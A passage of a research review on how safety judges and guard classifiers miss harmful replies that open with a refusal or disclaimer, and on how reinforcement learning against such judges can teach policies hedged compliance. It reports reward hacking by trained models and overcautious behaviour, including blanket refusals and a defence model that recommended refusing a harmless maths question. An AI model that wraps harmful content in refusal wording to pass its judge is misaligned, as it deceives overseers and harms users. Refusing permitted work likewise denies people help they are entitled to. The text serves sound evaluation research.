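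Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. The general grading prompt may also have contributed for GPT-4o-mini, since it has the judge check whether the reply contains usable material such as steps, methods or code. A false news story contains none of these, so the judge may have been close to a "harmless" verdict before the refusal changed its decision. The numbers in each category are small, and either explanation would need a larger test.

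How often the verdict flipped also depended on which model wrote the reply. After the token refusal, GPT-4o-mini flipped on 39% of the replies by Vicuna-13B and 26% of those by Llama-2-7B, but on 8% of those by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. All four models are several years old, and about 60% of the replies break off mid-sentence because they reached a length limit. The overall rate of 19.9% is an average over this mix of models, and replies from current models could give a much higher or lower rate.

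*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about applying such figures from one model's replies to another's. Its human labellers rated 6,642 replies to harmful requests from four newer open models, with some replies produced under attack. They counted a reply with caveats or disclaimers as harmful if it complied even in part. The accuracy of four safety judges varied with the model that wrote the reply, the attack and the subject, and averaged only slightly better than a coin toss. However, the labellers saw only replies that another judge had already flagged, so the sample had far fewer easy cases than a judge would face with ordinary replies.

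### Checking the verdicts against people

A flip is an error by the judge only if the original label was right, and JailbreakBench's labels come from a classifier. Zhou and colleagues therefore had people review 145 items, including 100 flips. The reviewers agreed in every case that the addition left the content unchanged, and confirmed 90 of the 100 flips as errors by the judge.

The benchmark had labelled the other ten replies as refusals, but the reviewers found usable harmful content in all of them, often inside a role-play. So the reviewers upheld all 44 flips in which a harmful reply had passed as harmless, the kind that matters most for hedged compliance.

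The check was not very independent, because one of the two reviewers was an author of the study and the other worked in the same laboratory. The second reviewer covered only 40 of the items. About half of the flips they examined came from the phrase-matching judge.

### A refusal sentence by itself

The two additions with the largest effects each combined several elements. The token refusal also switched to speaking hypothetically, and the educational claim mentioned both a course and an authorised exercise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which elements caused the effects.

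Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested the effect of a refusal on its own. They inserted one sentence into harmful replies, either one of three refusals or one of three controls. The controls were a line introducing the information, a note that the topic raises safety considerations, and an irrelevant fact about geography. Of the nine guard classifiers they tested, none of which Zhou and colleagues had used, WildGuard was the most vulnerable. When the sentence came at the start of the reply, at least one of the refusals flipped WildGuard's verdict on 37.7% of the harmful replies, while the three controls together flipped it on 0.7%. A refusal can therefore fool this guard without any hypothetical framing.

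Feng and colleagues divide by all the harmful replies, including those the guard had missed from the start, so their percentages are smaller than flip rates. WildGuard had initially caught 67.4% of these replies. Its flip rate would be about 56% if measured against only those correct verdicts, as in the table above.

More complete refusals changed WildGuard's verdict more often. Adding a bare statement of inability changed the verdict on 4.6% of the harmful replies, compared with 21.4% for a full sentence declining the request and 37.7% for the same sentence with an apology. The apology alone changed 7.1%. WildGuard therefore seems to respond much more to how clearly the added words express a refusal than to individual keywords.

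WildGuard's training data offer a likely explanation. They include 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". WildGuard's rules for human annotators allow a reply to be both a refusal and harmful, but the training data contain no such reply to a harmful prompt. A guard trained on these examples could do well by treating any sign of refusal as evidence that the reply is safe.

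Other guards fit this pattern. GuardReasoner was trained on data in which only 0.6% of refusals to harmful prompts were labelled harmful. Adding a refusal changed the verdict on 21.7% of harmful replies for its smaller version and 16.0% for its larger one. For two guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe replies, including redirections and explanations of the danger, the rates were 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their results with the control sentences. The guards also differ in design and size, so the comparison can't prove that the training data caused the difference.

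Misclassifying the whole reply as a refusal explains only some of the judge's errors. When a refusal sentence flipped WildGuard's verdict on harm, its separate verdict on refusal also changed in 62% of cases. For the larger version of Qwen3Guard, the figure was 19%. In the remaining cases, the sentence changed the verdict on harm to harmless but left the verdict on refusal unchanged.

Feng and colleagues also weakened the shortcut without retraining the guards. In seven of them, they switched off the internal components that contributed most to the shortcut, which made up at most 8.6% of the total. The average share of harmful replies whose verdicts flipped fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still detected real refusals almost as well as before, which suggests that they do not need the shortcut to do so.

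The position of the refusal made little difference. On a second set of test replies, adding a refusal flipped WildGuard's verdict on 55% to 59% of the harmful ones, whether it came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. A refusal at the end can therefore get a harmful reply past a guard, whereas the closing warning in the earlier experiment made Llama Guard 4 stricter. The two experiments used different guards and replies, but the contrast fits the idea that the content of the added sentence matters more than its position.

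### One model with two grading prompts

WildGuard's weakness probably comes from its training, but a judge that follows written instructions can also be weak because of those instructions. Zhou and colleagues tested two GPT-4o-mini judges on the same replies, changing only the grading prompt. After the token refusal, the flip rate was 19.9% with the general prompt and 1.7% with the content prompt.

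The general prompt told the judge to consider content and not tone, and warned that a reply can begin by refusing and still be harmful. Such replies still fooled the judge in a fifth of cases. The shorter prompt, modelled on the one in StrongREJECT, told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to check only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content.

GPT-4o-mini's errors therefore came from the combination of the model and the general prompt. The model was able to recognise the harm in nearly all of these replies, since it avoided most of the errors when given different instructions. The general prompt alone does not explain the errors, because Qwen-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b used the same prompt and all had flip rates below 1% for the token refusal.

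The two prompts differ in length, wording and what they count as harmful, so it is unknown which of these made the difference. The general prompt lists refusing and adding disclaimers among the things that do not make a reply harmful. That is correct for a reply that does nothing else, but a small model might match the opening refusal to that line and ignore the rest of the reply. Testing this would require changing one sentence of the prompt at a time, which Zhou and colleagues did not do.

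Rewriting a judge's prompt does not fix every fault. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One definition counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Following the new definitions would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on one set of prompts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the definition barely changed their accuracy. When the researchers kept the same rules but called the two categories 1 and 2 instead of safe and unsafe, the judges followed the altered definitions more than twice as well.

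These judges mainly assessed users' requests, not models' replies, but the two results are compatible. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to adopt a definition of harm that conflicted with their training, and the judges mostly kept to the definition they had learned. Under the content prompt, GPT-4o-mini had to apply a familiar idea of harm and ignore how a reply was presented, which should be easier. A developer can therefore reasonably hope that a better prompt will reduce the effect of cautious wording, but should measure whether it does. Zhou and colleagues' whole experiment cost less than ten dollars in API fees, so it is cheap to check a judge this way before using it as a reward.

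Neither comparison of prompts shows how the most capable judges would treat a token refusal. Zhou and colleagues chose their general-purpose judges partly for cost, and all were small or mid-sized models in their makers' lineups. Developers often choose training judges for cost too, so these models are relevant, but their flip rates cannot be assumed to hold for frontier models.

### Rewriting the reply in another style

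Real models usually express caution or informality throughout an answer, rather than adding a fixed sentence to an otherwise unchanged one. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this by instructing a language model to rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as a list, as formal news and as a narrative, while keeping the meaning and information. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99 to 100% of cases.

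The table shows the share of harmful replies that each of four judges missed.

| Judge | Original | List | News | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The narrative style raised the rate of missed harm by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.20 for ShieldGemma. Lists slightly improved the overall accuracy of all four judges. The study had only 50 harmful replies, so each counts for 0.02. The largest increase therefore amounts to 12 replies, and WildGuard's to 5. The study also tested deliberate attacks on the judges, some of which degraded their performance far more than any change of style.

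For three of the judges, the narrative style also reduced false alarms on harmless replies, so it made them less likely to flag replies in general. Llama Guard 3 instead became more likely to flag them, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.12 to 0.18.

This test rewrites replies as stories instead of adding disclaimers, so it extends the finding beyond cautious wording. It is also less tightly controlled than adding a sentence to an unchanged reply. The human labels were only "harmful" or "harmless", so a rewritten reply could lose useful detail and still keep its label. For example, if break-in instructions became a story about a thief, a person might rightly call both versions harmful even though the story no longer named the tool that opens the lock.

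## How training turns a judge's error into a habit

In the experiments on judges, researchers wrote the token refusals and attached them to finished replies. A policy in training has to produce such wording itself, and keeps doing so only if the reward favours it over the alternatives, including a plain refusal. As a result, many of a judge's errors never affect the policy.

### Random errors and systematic errors

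Suppose a tenth of a policy's harmful replies are hedged. Two judges each miss a tenth of the harmful replies and never flag a harmless one, so they have the same error rate on a fixed test. Judge A misses replies at random, while judge B misses exactly the hedged ones. Under judge A, hedged and unhedged harmful replies both get an average reward of 0.1, compared with 1.0 for a refusal, so hedging doesn't increase the reward. Under judge B, every hedged harmful reply gets 1.0 and every unhedged one gets 0.

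Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it doesn't depend on the request or the reply once the correct verdict is known, and systematic if it does. For random errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, give a simple formula. Let t be 1 for a harmless reply and 0 for a harmful one, a the rate at which the judge accepts harmful replies, and b the rate at which it flags harmless ones. Then

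average reward = a + (1 − a − b) · t

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the first a and leaves the correct signal multiplied by 1 − a − b, or 0.9 for judge A. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same quantity to predict whether a policy will learn. A positive value slows learning, zero stops it, and a negative value reverses it. Judge B has the same a and b, but the formula doesn't describe its rewards because the score it gives a harmful reply depends on the reply's wording.

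Random errors mislead individual updates, but over thousands of replies the pushes towards hedging and away from it roughly cancel. Averaging over more samples reduces the effect of this random noise but does not remove a consistent bias in the reward, as *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

The same difference appears when a judge compares pairs. Suppose two replies are equally harmful, but only one has a warning. A judge that errs at random picks each one half the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward model learns to score them equally. If the judge instead picks the reply with the warning 70% of the time, the fitted reward difference is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and extra pairs only make that estimate more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this theoretical argument about human raters whose condition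 shifts their judgments in a consistent direction, and it applies equally to an AI judge.

Reward models can tolerate many random labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, when 25% of its training labels were random, and 0.532 when all of them were. Policies can also tolerate some wrong rewards. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of its maths questions reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But a different model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

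Egashira and colleagues compared both types of error on arithmetic problems, using a checker that knew the correct answers. When they flipped verdicts at random, the models mostly learned more slowly but reached similar accuracy. They then made the checker accept any reply containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", a model learned to write imitation code with invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. By then nearly every reply earned full reward, so further training did little to improve accuracy.

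A token refusal could work like "Certainly", since a policy can put it in front of almost any content. If the judge accepted whatever followed, training would not push the policy to remove the harm. This is an inference from work on arithmetic, where researchers know the correct answer. Most of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey concern mathematics, and 44 use a Qwen model.

### The policy has to write the pattern first

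Training can reinforce only replies that the policy generates. If 5% of its replies to a harmful request are hedged, about a third of eight-reply groups will contain at least one hedged reply. At 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred will, so the judge's weakness has almost no effect on the update.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) combines the two conditions into a measure called exposure, which is the rate at which the policy produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of replies in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

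They tested this measure by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with AI judges that sometimes accept worthless answers such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never wrote these by itself, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matching any of the 14 patterns under study. In three training runs without further preparation, it did not exploit the judges. The researchers then planted the patterns through fine-tuning, each in 0.3% to 4% of the examples.

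Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 of them was it also the pattern the judge accepted most often, and in only 2 was it the one the policy produced most often. A list of the judge's errors would therefore have been a poor guide to what the policy would learn. The evidence comes from one small model and planted patterns, but a policy should find hedging more easily than a lone bracket because chat models already write apologies and warnings.

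Even a pattern that the policy can produce may take a long time to spread. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with a judge that scored replies against written criteria (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a reply showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a blessing. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never in the other two.

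Features that already tended to accompany good answers spread sooner. Blessings were about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones at the start, and the policy began exploiting them after 68 steps. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy took 460 steps to begin exploiting it. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that come with them. Apologies and warnings commonly accompany real refusals, which a harmlessness judge rightly rewards, so this wording might also spread early. But it would spread as part of refusals, and hedged compliance appears only if the policy combines this wording with harmful content.

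Some systematic errors do not grow during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding study in which flawed tests accepted some wrong programs. The flaws inflated the training reward, but the amount of wrongly accepted code did not increase over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate tests was unaffected.

### A worked example

A short calculation shows how a judge's error competes with other rewards. In the form that Wang and colleagues give in their survey of reward hacking, training with a penalty on distance from the starting policy maximises

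average reward − β · D(π, π₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting version π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the optimum, the value of r − β · log(π/π₀) must be the same for every reply. If it were higher for one reply, the policy could gain by moving some probability to it. Rearranging gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

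where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). If a reply starts at zero, it stays at zero, which is the formula's version of the need for exploration.

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy initially refuses harmful requests 50% of the time, complies openly 45% and gives hedged compliance 5%, so a tenth of its harmful replies are hedged. The judge gives refusals a harmlessness score of 1.0, open compliance 0.05 and hedged compliance 0.24. The hedged replies are as harmful as the open ones, so the extra 0.19 is the judge's error. The example uses β = 0.5.

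With harmlessness as the only reward, the three multipliers are exp(2) = 7.39, exp(0.1) = 1.11 and exp(0.48) = 1.62. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 3.69, 0.50 and 0.08. Dividing each by their total, 4.27, gives 86.5% refusals, 11.6% open compliance and 1.9% hedged compliance.

Hedging has become rarer, but it now makes up 14% of the harmful replies, up from 10%. Lee and colleagues call this pattern concentration. Training reduces the harm that the judge misses, but it removes harm faster when the judge recognises it, so the missed harm becomes a larger share of what remains.

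Adding a helpfulness reward on the same prompts, with 0.1 for refusals, 0.9 for open compliance and 0.85 for hedged compliance, brings the total rewards to 1.10, 0.95 and 1.09 respectively. Hedging rises to about 5.6% of replies, slightly above its starting level. Lee and colleagues call an increase in the amount of passed harm "escape", and they observed both patterns in real training runs.

If the judge makes a larger error and gives hedged compliance a harmlessness score of 0.6, hedging rises to about 10.8%, more than double its starting level.

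| Illustrative case | Refusal | Open compliance | Hedged compliance | Hedged share of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Harmlessness reward only | 86.5% | 11.6% | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| Helpfulness reward added | 56.7% | 37.8% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Helpfulness reward and larger judge error | 53.5% | 35.7% | 10.8% | 23.2% |

The example simplifies by treating hedged replies as harmful replies that the judge passed. A judge with a cut-off of 0.5 would still flag a hedged reply that scored 0.24, and would pass one only in the last case.

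In this example, hedging becomes more common only when the helpfulness reward is combined with the judge's error. If the judge had scored hedged compliance at 0.05, like open compliance, hedging would have fallen to 3.9%, even with the same helpfulness reward.

A smaller β makes all of these effects larger. With β at 0.1 and harmlessness as the only reward, hedging falls to about one reply in 20,000 but makes up 43% of the few harmful replies. With the helpfulness reward and the larger error, hedging rises to 73% of all replies. Lee and colleagues used a β much smaller than 0.5 in their main runs. But the formula gives the end point of unlimited training, and real runs stop long before that. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so its β isn't directly comparable to the one in the formula.

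### Why refusal usually wins

When harmlessness is the only reward, hedged compliance has to compete with refusal, which already earns nearly the maximum, is short, and works for almost any harmful request. In the worked example, hedged compliance would become more common only if the judge scored it above about 0.74. At a score of 0.6, its share would fall from 5% to 3.8%.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, found this pull towards refusal in practice. In early runs, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on harmful prompts, with a moderation filter providing the safety reward. The reward quickly reached its maximum, replies became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. They note that a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could earn such a reward by saying "I'm sorry", remarking that cocktails are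 sweet, or leaving the reply blank. To prevent this, they added harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness.

Reward models trained only on harmlessness data appear to have a related weakness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), they performed best overall but did worse on tasks where they should prefer a suitable answer to a refusal.

Training therefore produces hedged compliance only if a competing reward favors answering over refusing, or if the judge errs enough to score hedged compliance almost as high as a refusal. The competing reward matters most if it applies to harmful prompts, as in the worked example. Lee and colleagues gave their helpfulness reward only on borderline and ordinary prompts, so it could encourage compliance with harmful requests only if the habit of answering carried over.

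Training can also reinforce hedging because the policy never refuses a particular prompt, which leaves no refusals in the group to outscore the hedged answer. Suppose a GRPO group contains four refusals, three open answers and one hedged answer, with the original harmlessness scores from the example. The hedged answer scores below the group's average and gets an advantage of −0.68, so training makes it less likely. If the policy never refuses the prompt, the group might instead contain seven open answers and one hedged answer. The hedged answer still scores only 0.24, but its advantage is now +2.65. Its lead over the open answers is small, but their scores are all the same, so dividing by the group's standard deviation produces a large advantage.

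The maths experiments by Lyu and colleagues show a similar effect. The policy used exploits only on hard problems, where it rarely found the correct answer and an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy ones. For a harmlessness judge, the closest equivalent of a hard problem is a request that the policy seldom refuses, perhaps because the user has disguised its purpose. A policy could plausibly learn to refuse obviously harmful requests but hedge on these.

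### What would establish reward hacking

An increase in disclaimers during training is not enough to show reward hacking. To make a convincing case, researchers would have to show that the judge made the error before training, that training increased the amount of harmful content the judge passed, and that the content of the replies did not improve.

Testing the judge on a fixed set of replies before training can establish the first point. Lee and colleagues did this for Jev, counting only verdicts given with at least 93% confidence. Among these, Jev passed 30 of the 267 replies that people had labelled harmful and flagged no harmless ones. The replies that become common during training should also be the kind the judge missed beforehand. Otherwise, the policy may have moved to replies that are harder to judge.

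For the second point, researchers need to measure passed harm as a share of all replies to harmful prompts. Its share of the remaining harm can rise just because the policy produces less harm of other kinds, as in concentration. Lee and colleagues compare the first 50 steps of a run with steps 150 to 299. They count the change as escape only if its entire 95% confidence interval is above zero. If the interval includes zero, they leave the decision to human reviewers.

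This measurement requires a second judge that plays no part in the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the scores of a training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, and checks whether they diverge during training. A judge that is always slightly lenient raises all its scores by the same amount, which neither creates nor hides a divergence. But the stronger judge can also be wrong, and if it also overrates cautious wording, both sets of scores could rise together while the harm stayed the same.

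To show that the content did not improve, researchers have to read the replies or grade them with the warnings removed. If the remaining instructions are as useful as those from early in training, the policy has changed only its wording. If they contain less usable detail, at least part of the increase in the judge's score may be justified.

Concentration doesn't meet these criteria, because the amount of passed harm falls. Escape meets the second criterion but not necessarily the third. In the worked example with the smaller error, passed harm rose, but harmful replies overall fell from 50% to 43% because the policy also refused more. They would have fallen to 42% with a judge that recognised hedged compliance, so the smaller error added about one percentage point to the share of harmful replies, and the larger error added about four.

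The strongest evidence would be the same comparison in real training, between two runs with the same starting policy and prompts that differ only in whether the judge makes the error. Lyu and colleagues did something similar in mathematics by using a rule to block one pattern the judge accepted. When they blocked the pattern that had spread first in an earlier run, exploitation began 10 or 20 steps later and moved to another pattern. That shows the judge's acceptance was driving the behaviour, but also that the policy can exploit another error once one is fixed.

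### Other reasons a model might hedge

A policy may have learned to hedge from its fine-tuning data. Kim and colleagues, for example, first trained their model on about 3,600 example replies from another model, and did not require these to be perfectly safe. If such examples combine warnings with harmful content, the policy can learn to do the same before a judge scores any of its replies.

Imitation and reward can also work together. In a coding study described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers fine-tuned six models on data in which 1.2% of the examples involved cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, while the other four cheated rarely or never. Researchers can start to separate the two causes by measuring hedging after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. If hedging is already common after fine-tuning and does not increase,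 imitation is enough to explain it. If it increases, they still need to check whether the judge's error caused the change.

The policy may instead have learned to give legitimate partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that encourages this. Unsafe replies get no reward, and safe replies get more if they help the user, either directly or by offering safe alternatives without operational detail. Under this reward, cautious answers with general information should become more common even if the judge makes no errors. These answers may contain the same warnings as hedged compliance, so only the rest of their content distinguishes them.

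Finally, people may disagree about whether a reply is harmful, so the judge's supposed error may be a defensible verdict. The main reference judge used by Lee and colleagues labels replies safe, controversial or unsafe. They count controversial replies as safe, which limits their measurements to clear harm. If training moved a policy from clearly harmful answers to disputed ones, this measure would show an improvement, while a stricter one might show no change. They therefore repeat their comparisons under three other definitions of harm: a harmful verdict from a second reference judge, from both judges, or from either one. A rise in passed harm under all four definitions is harder to attribute to disagreement about what counts as harmful.

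## What models learned when trained against harmlessness judges

Only real training runs can show whether a policy learns hedged compliance, and few researchers have published what their models wrote by the end of training. The earliest reports, from 2022, describe models that became too cautious. Lee and colleagues (2026) examined most closely the harm that a training judge lets through. In one of their runs, the policy increasingly wrote replies that opened with a refusal but then gave the user the harmful content, and the judge accepted them.

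### History: evasive replies and stock reassurance

Anthropic's harmlessness judge in early 2022 was a preference model, a reward model trained on crowdworkers' choices between two replies. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help.

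Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on a hostile prompt, and recognising hostile prompts is easier to learn than being helpful. The preference data also showed what to avoid but not what a thoughtful refusal looks like, because the crowdworkers were trying to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two replies. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

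The same study tested how far a policy can exploit a preference model. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one as the reward. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but after about 150,000 samples the reward model rated the policy higher than the other model did. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. However, if the crowdworkers favoured evasive replies, that preference would be in both halves of the data, so this test would not reveal it.

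Later that year, Anthropic replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this in *Constitutional AI* partly to get rid of evasive replies, which they say the crowdworkers had rewarded. To evaluate the new models, they told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless replies. Under these instructions, a model trained on the old human labels scored worse on harmlessness as training went on. The researchers suspect it was becoming increasingly evasive, which the new instructions penalised.

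In the new method, an AI judge used a written principle to choose between two replies to a harmful prompt. Its choices trained a preference model, which supplied the reward. The resulting policies were almost never evasive, but when training went on too long, some became overly harsh, and some added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, explained the damage racism does, and then assured the user that they were valued and worthy.

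The principles may have contributed to this. Under one of them, the judge had to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Adding a kind sentence can make a reply win that comparison without making it less harmful. Bai and colleagues do not trace the reassurance to a particular principle, but they report that rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation seemed to help.

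Softer labels also made the trained policies' replies less extreme. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it gave its choice a probability close to 100%. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% trained the preference model to treat the winning reply as only slightly better.

Anthropic's two studies show that a policy will repeat a phrase its judge scores highly, even where the phrase adds nothing. Neither study describes harm hidden behind the wording. "I can't answer that" gives the user nothing, and the reply about race was correct.

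*HRLAIF* (2024) describes another method of training with AI feedback, in which the label depends partly on caution. Its grading prompt has the judge decide whether a question is malicious and whether the reply fails to include a well-intentioned reminder. A reply containing ten chemtrail tweets could pass that test if it opened with a note that scientists have found no evidence for chemtrails. A judge may thus reward disclaimer compliance even when it follows the prompt correctly. The prompt shows how such an incentive can arise, but it is not evidence that a policy learned to exploit it.

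Two later studies also report side effects of safety training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) prints sample replies from models that had exploited their reward, and labels some of them "overly cautious responses". One of these apologizes, declines to give advice on self-harm, and then suggests healthy ways to manage stress. The researchers picked the samples as illustrations, so the samples can't show how common such replies were.

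In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure on Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's. The attack success rate fell by 40.8%, and helpfulness scores fell by 9.8%. The final model also showed clear signs of model collapse, a breakdown in the quality of its text. Zhang suggests that small models may write too poorly to learn from their own output. If so, some of the apparent safety gain could come from text too broken to be useful to an attacker.

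### A defence model that recommended refusing a maths question

Researchers still see blanket caution when they train on harmful prompts alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to protect larger ones. The small model writes a short safety note for each prompt, which the larger model reads before the prompt itself. The guard classifier Qwen3Guard then labels the larger model's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the small model gets a reward of 1, 0.5 or 0, respectively.

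When the training prompts were all harmful, the small model learned to recommend refusal even for harmless ones. In the researchers' example, a user asked how many children were following an ice cream truck. The small model wrote a safety note describing the prompt as an attempt to get past safety filters with a hypothetical scenario, and instructed the larger model to refuse. The larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, replied that it could not fulfil requests that might be used to create harm. Without the note, it solved the problem correctly.

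The small model probably learned this wording by imitation. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples in which the notes for harmful prompts mostly began with phrases such as "Warning" or "Please refuse". The reward then did not favor using these phrases selectively, because recommending refusal is never a mistake when every prompt is harmful.

To fix this, the researchers added 1,000 maths problems that Llama-3.1-70B had solved in all 16 attempts, and rewarded the small model when Llama answered correctly. If Llama then got one wrong, the safety note was very likely the cause. Nearly all the answers were correct, which left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from, so the researchers also added a small bonus for short answers.

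One example can't show how often the first version blocked harmless prompts, but this is a clear case of over-refusal. The larger model's refusal contained no harmful content.

### A graded reward reduced the harm that the judge missed

Lee and colleagues looked directly for harmful replies that the training judge had accepted. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models that already declined many harmful requests, and compared six versions of the reward:

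- one minus the probability of harm according to Jev, the commercial judge
- the same reward, with a helpfulness score added on borderline and ordinary prompts
- a yes-or-no reward based on whether Jev's probability was below 0.5
- Jev's probability where it was confident, and a yes-or-no verdict from gpt-4o-mini where it was not
- a yes-or-no verdict from gpt-4o-mini on every reply to a harmful prompt
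- one minus the probability of harm according to WildGuard

Each version had two runs with different random seeds, which change the prompt order and the replies the policy samples. Lee and colleagues tried the yes-or-no Jev reward and the WildGuard reward only on Llama. Three extra Llama runs with other training settings brought the total to 23.

Two reference judges that were not used in the reward then scored the replies. The main one was the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, and the second was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A harmful reply counted as "passed harm" only if the training judge had been confident that it was harmless, which meant a harm probability of about 0.07 or less for Jev and 0.01 or less for WildGuard.

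With Jev's probability as the reward, passed harm fell in all 11 runs according to Qwen3Guard, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% of replies to harmful prompts in the first 50 steps to 0.54% in steps 150 to 299. According to gpt-oss-120b, passed harm fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

Harm that Jev confidently missed mostly fell more slowly than other harm, so it made up a growing share of the total. In the main run, Qwen3Guard labelled 10.3% of replies unsafe in the early steps and 3.0% in the late ones. The harm Jev confidently missed fell by 64% and the rest by 72%, so the missed share rose from 14% to 18%. With the second seed, it rose from 12.5% to 32%. Across the 11 runs and four definitions of harm, the share rose in 37 of 44 comparisons, although only 18 of these increases were significant and the comparisons overlap heavily.

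These runs are weak evidence about cautious wording, because simple additions to a reply rarely change Jev's verdict. Jev's question includes an instruction to judge the content and ignore any claims in the reply about its own safety. Before training, Lee and colleagues appended an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to harmful replies. At most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts flipped, and none of its confident verdicts did.

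The policies mostly learned to refuse. In two of the Llama runs, refusals made up 94.5% of the replies from late in training that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe. This fits the expectation that policies usually learn to refuse when harmlessness is the only reward on harmful prompts.

Training also made the models less useful on other prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions, gpt-oss-120b rated the trained Llama models' replies better than the original's only 23% and 34% of the time. Their average reply shrank from 444 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 183 and 283. Qwen refused 18% of the hardest safe prompts in OR-Bench before training, and 48% and 77% afterwards.

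Adding the helpfulness score raised Llama's AlpacaEval results to 59% and 53%. Passed harm still fell in all four runs that used the score, possibly because the score did not apply to harmful prompts, unlike the helpfulness reward in the earlier worked example.

### A yes-or-no reward from the same judge increased it

The table shows passed harm in the Llama runs at the main training settings, as a percentage of replies to harmful prompts. Each cell gives the change from early to late steps for the two seeds. The last column instead gives the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded after training, compared with 28.7% before.

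| Reward | Passed harm according to Qwen3Guard | Passed harm according to gpt-oss-120b | HarmBench attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48 → 0.54; 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44; 1.12 → 0.72 | 4.0%; 15.3% |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness | 1.25 → 0.47; 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41; 0.84 → 0.45 | 1.7%; 3.3% |
| Jev's yes or no | 2.41 → 3.93; 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98; 1.49 → 2.16 | 16.3%; 16.7% |
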